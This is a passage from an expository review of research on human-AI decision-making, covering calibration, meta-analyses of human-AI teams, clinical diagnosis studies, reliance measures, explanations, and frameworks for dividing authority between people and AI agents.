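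Confidence is one possible guide to who is right. Suppose that a person is right on 70% of questions of every kind and can work with one of two systems. System A is right 80% of the time but always sounds equally sure, so the pair can do no better than follow it and score 80%. System B is right only 75% of the time, but it gets 95% right on the half of the questions it is sure about and 55% right on the rest. If the pair follows B when it is sure and the person when it isn't, they score 82.5%, so the less accurate system is the better partner. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) derives the general conditions under which this happens and reports real cases, found by combining people's answers with those of image classifiers. Because a statistical rule chose between the answers, the results show the gains that confidence makes possible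 but don't show how people use it.

### The "no free lunch" result

The pair in this example knows how often system B is right at each level of confidence. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that even this knowledge does not guarantee a good result. In their setting, each party states the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Both parties are perfectly calibrated, so when either gives a 70% chance, the answer is yes 70% of the time. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or by following whoever is more confident.

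Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the questions are. This is a lower standard than complementarity, which requires beating the more accurate party. Yet they prove that the only reliable rules always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain.

An invented example shows how the sensible rule of following whoever is more confident can fail. In the example's third group, the person and the AI system always give the same answer.

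| Questions | Person right | System right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 where the person is 90% sure and the system 60% | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 where the system is 90% sure and the person 60% | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 where both are 60% sure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 21 | 20 |

Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same 30 questions, and the pair always goes with whichever is more confident. Both are well calibrated, since each is right on 9 of the 10 questions about which it is 90% sure and on 12 of the 20 about which it is 60% sure. Each gets 21 right alone, but the pair gets only 20, because the less confident party is right both times they disagree. Calibration measures how often each party is right overall at a given level of confidence, not how often it is right when the other disagrees. Someone with a record of past disagreements would learn to follow the less confident party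 and get 22 right.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't imply that combining judgments usually fails. Following the more confident party may work well on most real questions. The theorem also assumes that nobody knows how the two parties' errors are related. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem. The errors may be independent, as in the classic argument for juries, or the pair may learn from past cases when each party tends to be right. The exception for certainty suggests a more modest arrangement, in which one party decides and the other only corrects obvious mistakes.

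Some joint decisions fall outside this framework. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are more than two options, a person and a system may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first. A doctor might think of a third diagnosis while working out why the system's suggestion can't be right.

### What 106 experiments found

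Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so there were 370 results in all.

The team used Hedges' g to compare results measured in different units. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how widely they vary), with a small correction for sample size. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

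On average, the pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the imaginary test, the pairs would score about 6 points higher than the person alone and about 2 points lower than the better of the two.

These averages combine very different results. When people working alone did better than the system alone, the pair usually beat both (g = 0.46). When the system did better, the pair usually did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns using the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the system 73% and the pair 90%.

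Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the pairs, so their judgement mattered. But stubbornness could produce part of the pattern even without any difference in judgement. Someone who ignores all advice scores the same as they would alone. By this measure, they lose nothing if they are better than the system, but if the system is better, they lose the full difference between the two scores. In Berger and colleagues' data, people do tend to keep their own answers. Stubbornness can't explain the gains, though, because a pair can only beat both parties if the person sometimes takes good advice.

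The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a video was fake, the pairs did worse on average than the better party alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pairs did better on average (g = 0.19). A press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), reported that pairs were "often better" than either party at creative tasks. The evidence for this is weak, because only 34 of the results concerned creative tasks and the true average could easily be zero or slightly negative. There is stronger evidence that the two kinds of task differ. Vaccaro and colleagues think they differ because creative work has parts that suit each party. A person might decide what a picture should show and leave the system to fill in the details, whereas in most of the decision tasks both parties answered the whole question.

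Average accuracy also leaves out one of the main reasons for involving a person. A referee objected in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that people supervise AI systems in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare but disastrous errors. A doctor who wrongly overrides a system on five minor complaints, but once stops it from missing a cancer, has made the decisions less accurate overall and may well have done more good than harm. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and recommend measures that reflect how much harm each kind of error does. A hospital would still need evidence that doctors catch the disastrous errors to justify their role this way.

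### Does the finding hold for newer AI?

Most of the systems in these experiments were much simpler than today's language models, and the results varied within the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss compared with the person or the AI system, whichever did better alone.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Excluding eight unusual experiments changed the second figure to −0.20. Both estimates are compatible with the earlier −0.23, so they are not evidence that people and AI systems now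 work together less well than before.

Only 54 of the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* measured how well the AI system did alone. The other nearly 400 experiments can show that AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI. AI agents also did most of the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The team had a second AI model check 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and it found no errors in the extracted figures. The team cautions that agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is accurate, and calls for larger independent checks.

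Few of the experiments could have used the models of late 2026, because *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time. If a system improves while the people stay the same, complementarity becomes harder to achieve. If the system in the worked example improved from 80% to 95% accuracy, with errors still independent of the person's, the best possible joint score would be 98.5%, only 3.5 points above the system's own. The pair would beat the system alone only if the person settled more than 89% of their disagreements correctly. On such tasks, a person adds little to average accuracy unless they know something that the system doesn't.

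### Doctors and language models

Some of the best evidence that people and language models can do better together than either alone comes from medical diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written descriptions of patients from an online platform, where physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They gave the same descriptions to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

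The researchers then used a formula to combine the lists. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate the list's source had been on other cases, and the diagnosis with the most points came first on the combined list.

Combining one physician's list of possible diagnoses with one model's gave better results than either list alone, and larger mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding a physician helped, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model.

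Open-ended questions also make agreement more informative. On a yes-or-no question, two parties who are both wrong give the same answer. In medicine there are thousands of possible diagnoses, and when a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first. A diagnosis they agreed on was therefore more likely to be right. The formula had both advantages that Peng and colleagues' theorem leaves out, since the errors were fairly independent and the weights came from past cases.

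In a 2024 randomised trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model as well as their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

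The trial scored physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses, so its figures are not directly comparable with Zöller and colleagues'. The two studies also combined doctors and models differently. Zöller and colleagues' formula always counted the model's answer, while the physicians in the trial had to decide what to ask the model and whether to believe it. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed good answers, as people in Berger and colleagues' data dismissed much of the correct advice.

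Doctors may benefit most from an AI system when diagnosing diseases they know little about. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians improved most on extremely rare diseases, which they had diagnosed worst on their own. They also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong one. Their improvement is augmentation, and it is complementarity only if the physicians and the system together also outperform the system alone.

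Zöller and colleagues used selected written cases, which probably included too few of the straightforward complaints that doctors see every day. They regard the improvement as an upper limit on what to expect in practice. The physicians also never saw the models' answers or the combined lists. Studies have yet to test whether doctors shown such a list would use it well or override it as readily as the professionals in Campagner and colleagues' studies did.

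## Helping people tell good AI advice from bad

A doctor who sees an AI system's diagnosis has to decide whether to accept it. Designers have tried to help by adding explanations and confidence scores, or by making people think before they see the advice. Some of these aids only make people follow a system more or less often, which is easy to mistake for helping them tell good advice from bad.

### Counting good and bad switches

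To measure how much people rely on AI advice, researchers usually ask a person for an answer, show them the AI system's answer, and then ask for a final one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this procedure to research on how people take advice from each other. A common measure is the switch fraction, which is how often people switch to the system's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases where the person and the system disagree, because otherwise nobody can tell whose answer the person followed.

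A switch fraction doesn't show whether people switched at the right times. In the earlier example, a person gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a system gets 80. They disagree on 38, and the system is right on 24 of those. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both fit this description and both switch 19 times.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the system was right (24 questions) | 17 | 10 |
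| Switches when the system was wrong (14 questions) | 2 | 9 |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |
| Final score | 85 | 71 |

Ana scores higher than the system, while Ben gains only one point from its advice. Two further measures distinguish them. Relative AI reliance is how often someone who starts out wrong accepts correct advice (71% for Ana, or 17 out of 24, and 42% for Ben). Relative self-reliance is how often someone who starts out right rejects wrong advice (86% for Ana and 36% for Ben). Researchers need both measures because a person who always switches to the AI's answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

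An aid can easily make people better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice, or the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people accepted more correct advice when its explanation included examples than when it only listed the features that mattered. But people who saw examples also gave up more of their own correct answers than people who got no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise.

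These counts judge each decision by how it turned out. If a system is right 95% of the time on some kind of question, following it may be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes "outcome-graded" from "strategy-graded" reliance.

### Explanations and agreement

Many researchers hoped that people would spot a system's mistakes if they could see its reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw an AI system's recommendation and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, it was a short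 argument written by one of the researchers.

The team chose reviews and questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. In most earlier studies the system was much more accurate than people, so anything that made them follow its advice more often would have raised their accuracy, even without improving their understanding.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's recommendations and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw its main reasons reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on this task or the others. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

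Later evidence is consistent with this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations made people follow advice more often, with no detectable difference between right and wrong advice. In one comparison, people overrode 40% of the wrong advice without explanations and 38% with them. The explanations still raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, as expected when people follow advice more often and most of it is right. A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found no significant difference between people's performance with and without explanations.

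### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. Suppose an AI system claims that there is a way through a maze. If it only answers "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, they can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding the path may be slow, but checking it is quick. (A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way through, so the check works better for some answers than for others.)

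A passage from a trusted source can settle a factual question, because the reader can see whether it contains the answer. When an AI judges whether a beer review is positive, highlighting the words that influenced it doesn't provide the same check, because the reader still has to work out whether the reviewer liked the beer.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's advice, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better, and in the remaining three it did better even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and the results were already published. Raters who didn't know the results would provide a better test.

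Even if the theory is right, many decisions can't be checked quickly. A judge who reads that a defendant is likely to reoffend can't verify the prediction at the time, however good the explanation.

When there is evidence for an AI system's answer, showing it may encourage more caution than explaining the answer does. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI system less, while people who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. But this may be because wary people are more likely to look for evidence.

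Detailed explanations might also make people feel that a decision is less their own. Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox*, had 557 business students read about workplace decisions, such as whom to hire, along with an AI system's recommendation. Students who saw six to eight bullet points of reasoning rated their ownership and control of the decisions at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for those who saw only a brief statement. The difference is small, and the study did not record whether students would follow the advice, so the weaker feeling of ownership may not have changed anyone's decision.

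### What a confidence score has to do

A useful confidence score must be both calibrated and higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A score can have either quality without the other.

Bansal and colleagues' system got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right. The 25 answers with the highest confidence included only one mistake, and the other 25 included seven, so the confidence scores gave some indication of which answers were more likely to be wrong. Displaying "84% sure" beside every answer would have matched the system's average accuracy exactly but given no such indication.

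Suppose a person is right on 82% of the reviews in each half. If they follow the system on the confident half and their own judgement on the rest, they can expect to get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 out of 50 right, or 89%. Participants also got 89%, although they may have done it another way. The experiment can't show how much the scores helped, because everyone who saw a recommendation also saw a score.

If the system had displayed 99% for the confident half and 97% for the rest, the scores would have separated the halves just as well, but few people would have bothered to check an answer marked 97%. Developers can often correct such overconfidence afterwards. Bansal and colleagues used isotonic regression, which compares a system's scores with its actual results and adjusts them without reversing their order. Because the order stays the same, the method does little for a score that is no higher for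 right answers than for wrong ones.

### Making people think first

Someone who accepts advice without thinking about the question won't notice a mistake, whatever information comes with the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think. For each photograph of a meal, their 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested substitutes, and explained how each compared on carbohydrate and flavour.

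Some participants saw the suggestions immediately, in some cases with a warning when the system was unsure. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestions. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Prompted to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
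| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts more than tripled people's accuracy on meals the system got wrong, though people without any AI still did far better on them. The three prompts did not differ significantly from one another, and the warning about uncertainty did not do significantly better than an explanation alone.

The prompts didn't raise overall accuracy. The system was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that when it was right, people were right about 72% of the time without prompts and 67% with them. The prompts seem to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad. Anyone who had always followed the system would have scored 75%, more than either group. Such prompts therefore make the most sense when following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

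People also found the system more complex with the prompts (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 without them). They liked and trusted it slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across all the versions, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses the version its users like best could therefore be choosing the one that misleads them most.

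Buçinca and colleagues report that the prompts helped people more if they enjoy hard thinking. When the system was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and the substitute right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

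### How radiologists combined AI predictions with their own

Professionals have trouble using AI advice too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients. With each X-ray, they saw predictions from an AI system called CheXpert, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. CheXpert estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

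CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to CheXpert's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when CheXpert gave a condition a probability near zero and fell when it gave an intermediate one. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%, so they could use information that CheXpert did not have.

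Extra information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists changed their minds. It uses odds, the probability that a patient has a condition divided by the probability that they don't. In simplified form, the version that fitted best was

final odds = (AI factor)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88,

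where the AI factor is how many times the system's prediction multiplies the usual odds of the condition. An ideal reasoner would use 1 for both exponents, and would count only what the system adds to their own evidence. The radiologists gave the system's evidence too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

A hypothetical case shows how these errors interact. Suppose a condition affects one patient in ten, so the usual odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a shadow and raises the probability to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The system also gives 50%, which multiplies the usual odds by 9. If the system has only picked up the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If it has found separate evidence that is just as strong, the odds should rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. According to the model, the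 radiologist ends up at 9^0.26, or about 1.8 to 1, in both situations. This is a probability of 64%, which is too high if the evidence is shared and much too low if it is separate.

This may be why uncertain predictions did harm. When CheXpert gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas an ideal reasoner with the same information would have lowered them. The researchers had not registered this model in advance, and they compared it with only a few alternatives. The experiment showed the harm from uncertain predictions directly, so that finding doesn't depend on the model.

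Agarwal and colleagues propose using CheXpert's prediction to decide who reads each X-ray. When CheXpert is confident, it does better alone than radiologists who can see its predictions, but when it is unsure, radiologists generally do better without seeing them. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, radiologists would read about half of the X-rays, mostly without AI, if a missed diagnosis was harmful enough. The best such arrangement would reduce the harm from errors and save $4.90 of the roughly $10 cost of each reading, compared with radiologists reading every X-ray unaided.

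These are calculations from the experiment, and radiologists might read images differently if they knew that they were only getting the difficult cases. If they learned to combine the AI's predictions with their own evidence properly, many more patients would benefit from having both a radiologist and AI. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not apply to generative AI, which can do more than supply a probability.

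### Radiologists with a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to different kinds of help from GPT-4, or none. One group saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, and another saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

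Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning got 12.2 percentage points more diagnoses right than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more than those who saw only the diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses barely support that conclusion. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant among cases that GPT-4 got right in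 every format or wrong in every format. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer, so it may miss part of the benefit.

More worryingly, radiologists given the list of five diagnoses chose the top one 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. The list should have encouraged them to consider alternatives, which doctors learn to do so that they don't settle on a diagnosis too early.

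In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers greatly reduced the benefit, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it. A fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis gives a doctor little to check unless it refers to something in the scan or the patient's notes.

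### Practice with feedback

People could learn when to trust a system by finding out each time whether it was right. Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' study never had that chance, but those in Bansal and colleagues' study learned after every answer whether they had been right. On the book reviews, where most people working alone could spot the system's mistakes, explaining the system's answer raised participants' accuracy by 5% when that answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the system less. Because every participant received feedback, the experiment can't show how much difference the feedback made.

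Practice can also teach people to trust a system too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had given them no reason to expect so many mistakes, so training might work better if it included a system's typical errors, about as often as they really occur, and showed people the right answers.

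In some jobs, the right answers are hard to get. A radiologist, for example, may never learn whether a faint shadow was pneumonia. Before their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues showed the radiologists 50 X-rays with CheXpert's predictions and information about its accuracy, but the radiologists still made the errors described above. The researchers also cite a finding that radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more from AI. People may therefore need feedback on their unaided answers as well as on the system's.

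### Losing the skill to check

Experience gave radiologists some protection against bad AI advice in the mammogram experiment, and they gain experience by reading images themselves. If AI systems do more of this work, doctors in training may never become good enough to catch the systems' mistakes, and experienced doctors may get out of practice. The experiment did not follow anyone's skill over time, so it can't show whether this happens.

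Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to depend on the system to point things out. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

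Hospitals could have doctors handle some cases without AI, which would keep their skills in use and reveal any decline. But those patients would lose any benefit the AI offers, so it may be better for doctors to practise on old cases with known diagnoses.

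## Dividing authority between people and AI systems

A hospital that has doctors diagnose some patients without AI has decided which diagnoses its AI system can influence. A company that uses AI agents must similarly decide who may propose an action, who approves or rejects it, who carries it out and who can stop it. The answers may differ between tasks, and even between steps of the same task.

### Levels of automation

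Engineers were dividing authority between people and computers long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles that work underwater by remote control. Deep dives were dangerous for people, and no computer of the time could do the work alone, so an operator and a computer had to divide it between them. Their scale of automation has ten levels, given here in slightly simplified form:

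1. The person does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if they ask.
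9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Up to level 5, nothing happens unless the person does something. At level 6, the action goes ahead unless the person objects. From level 7 up, the person has no say beforehand, and these levels differ mainly in what the person finds out.

A single scale of automation can't describe a system that does most of one kind of work and little of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divide the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree. For example, travel software might search and rank hundreds of flights by itself but leave the choice and the payment to the traveller.

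Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design first by its effects on the person, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions were secondary criteria. Their division also makes it easier to see that automating an early step can limit a later one. For example, if the software searches only for flights, a traveller who makes the final choice won't see trains among the options.

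### A scheme for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver is involved only when the agent can't solve a problem or needs sign-off for a consequential action. An observer can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but can't otherwise change what it does.

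The difference between a consultant and an approver can be subtle. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent writes a report on the economic effects of AI. It might ask a consultant what the report should be like, but with an approver it would choose a format itself and ask only for confirmation.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to consult its user before each step, while a program that can only do arithmetic may run all day unsupervised. In an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares with this one, higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI becomes more capable. Both views can be right, because capability limits how much autonomy an agent can use well, and a developer can always give it less.

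The level alone is a poor guide to risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones, which is a sensible general rule. But Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can make money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs only a click of approval first.

They also propose a way to measure an agent's autonomy. Testers first have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then give it more and more help until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, but not how much supervision it needs to avoid doing harm. An agent that passes a 90% threshold without help could still do something disastrous in the tasks it fails.

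### One trip, four arrangements

Suppose Maria has to be in Lisbon for a meeting at nine on Thursday morning. Her company's AI agent can search for flights and has a company card. The table shows what changes as the agent moves from level 4 to level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

| The agent | Maria must know | Time she needs | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a flight | Enough to judge the flight and book it | Perhaps 15 minutes | Better flights it left out; her own slips |
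| Buys it after she approves | Exactly what it will buy, and on what terms | A minute or two, whenever she is free | Faults the summary doesn't show; approval without reading |
| Buys it unless she stops it | The same, plus the deadline and how to object | Enough to notice, check and object before the deadline | The same, plus anything she misses while busy or asleep |
| Buys it and reports | What it bought and how to cancel | Enough to read the report while she can still cancel | Anything she can't undo; anything missing from the report |

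If the client has phoned Maria to move the meeting to Wednesday, the agent can't know. In the first two arrangements, she can catch the wrong date if she looks at it. In the third she also has to look in time, and in the fourth the company may already have lost the fare. But if her passport has expired and neither she nor the agent thinks to check, the problem will go unnoticed in all four.

The second and third arrangements differ in what happens if Maria does nothing. If the agent needs her approval, she ends up with no ticket, and the fare may go up while the agent waits. If the agent can buy unless she objects, she ends up with a ticket that may be wrong. A company should therefore prefer approval when a wrong purchase would be worse than a late one.

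A right to object gives people little control if they can't use it. If Maria usually takes three hours to see a message, a two-hour deadline gives her no control on most days, although the company's records will show that she had a chance to object. But if the airline refunds any ticket cancelled within 24 hours of purchase, an agent that buys first and reports immediately leaves her almost as much control as one that waits 24 hours for her veto.

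### When approval is worth asking for

The business-trip experiment described earlier found no clear difference in trust between people who confirmed a chatbot's request and people who didn't, so the case for approval rests mainly on the errors it prevents. A simple rule is to ask for approval when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the agent is about to make a mistake, d is the chance that the person would catch it, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the person's attention and of any delay.

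Suppose that asking Maria for approval costs £1.50 of her time and that she would catch half of the agent's mistakes. If a wrong ticket would cost the company £300, asking her is worthwhile if the agent gets more than 1% of tickets wrong. If the agent is only choosing her seat, and a bad one costs £10 in discomfort, asking her is worthwhile only if it gets more than 30% of seats wrong.

This rule favours approval when the stakes are high, the effects are irreversible or the instructions are unclear. High stakes raise L, so an action that could cost £1 million is worth checking even if the agent gets it wrong only once in 100,000 times. Irreversible effects also raise L, because L counts only what nobody can recover, and a full refund would bring it close to zero. Unclear instructions, such as "book something sensible", raise p. They may also raise d, because Maria knows what she meant and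 the agent has to guess.

The remaining factor is poor evidence of reliability, which makes p uncertain. An agent that gets a tenth of tickets wrong would still have a 12% chance of booking 20 in a row without a mistake, so a run of 20 is weak evidence that an agent is safe. A user would need to see about 300 correct bookings in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Even then, the record would apply only to similar trips and to the same version of the agent.

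Asking for approval too often can defeat its purpose, because people stop reading what they approve. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping and list preventing it among the open problems for designers. If Maria's chance of catching a mistake fell from 50% to 5%, having her approve tickets would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than 10% of them wrong. A company could therefore make her ticket approvals more useful by no longer asking her about seats. The rule also leaves out the good bookings she wrongly rejects, which count against asking for her approval.

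### Sending each case to the person or the system

An organisation can assign each case to either a person or the system, instead of having a person review the system's work. A case should go to the person if the reduction in the error rate, multiplied by the cost of an error, is greater than the cost of the person's attention. In the invented example below, a travel office receives 100 requests. On the 80 routine ones, the system gets 2% wrong and a member of staff gets 3% wrong. On the 20 unusual ones, such as trips through several countries with different visa rules, the system gets 25% wrong and the member of staff gets 8% wrong. Each error costs £200, and each request a person handles costs £10.

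| Who handles the requests | Expected errors | Cost of errors | Cost of attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System handles all | 6.6 | £1,320 | £0 | £1,320 |
| Person handles all | 4.0 | £800 | £1,000 | £1,800 |
| Person handles unusual ones | 3.2 | £640 | £200 | £840 |

Dividing the requests leads to fewer errors than giving them all to either party, and neither party has to judge whether the other is right. But the office has to know which requests are unusual. If it recognised only half of the unusual ones and sent the other half to the system, the total would rise to £1,080, still the lowest of the three.

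Agarwal and colleagues apply the same logic to chest X-rays, proposing that the system's confidence determine which images go to a radiologist. But a confident system may be wrong about a kind of case that is new to it, so an office using such a rule would occasionally have to send some cases to both the system and a person to check that its error rate estimates were still accurate.

### Letting people adjust the answer

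People may refuse an arrangement that would give them better results. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers.

In their first study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a standardised mathematics test, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers told them about a statistical model whose predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and using only their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half of its predictions, 73% did.

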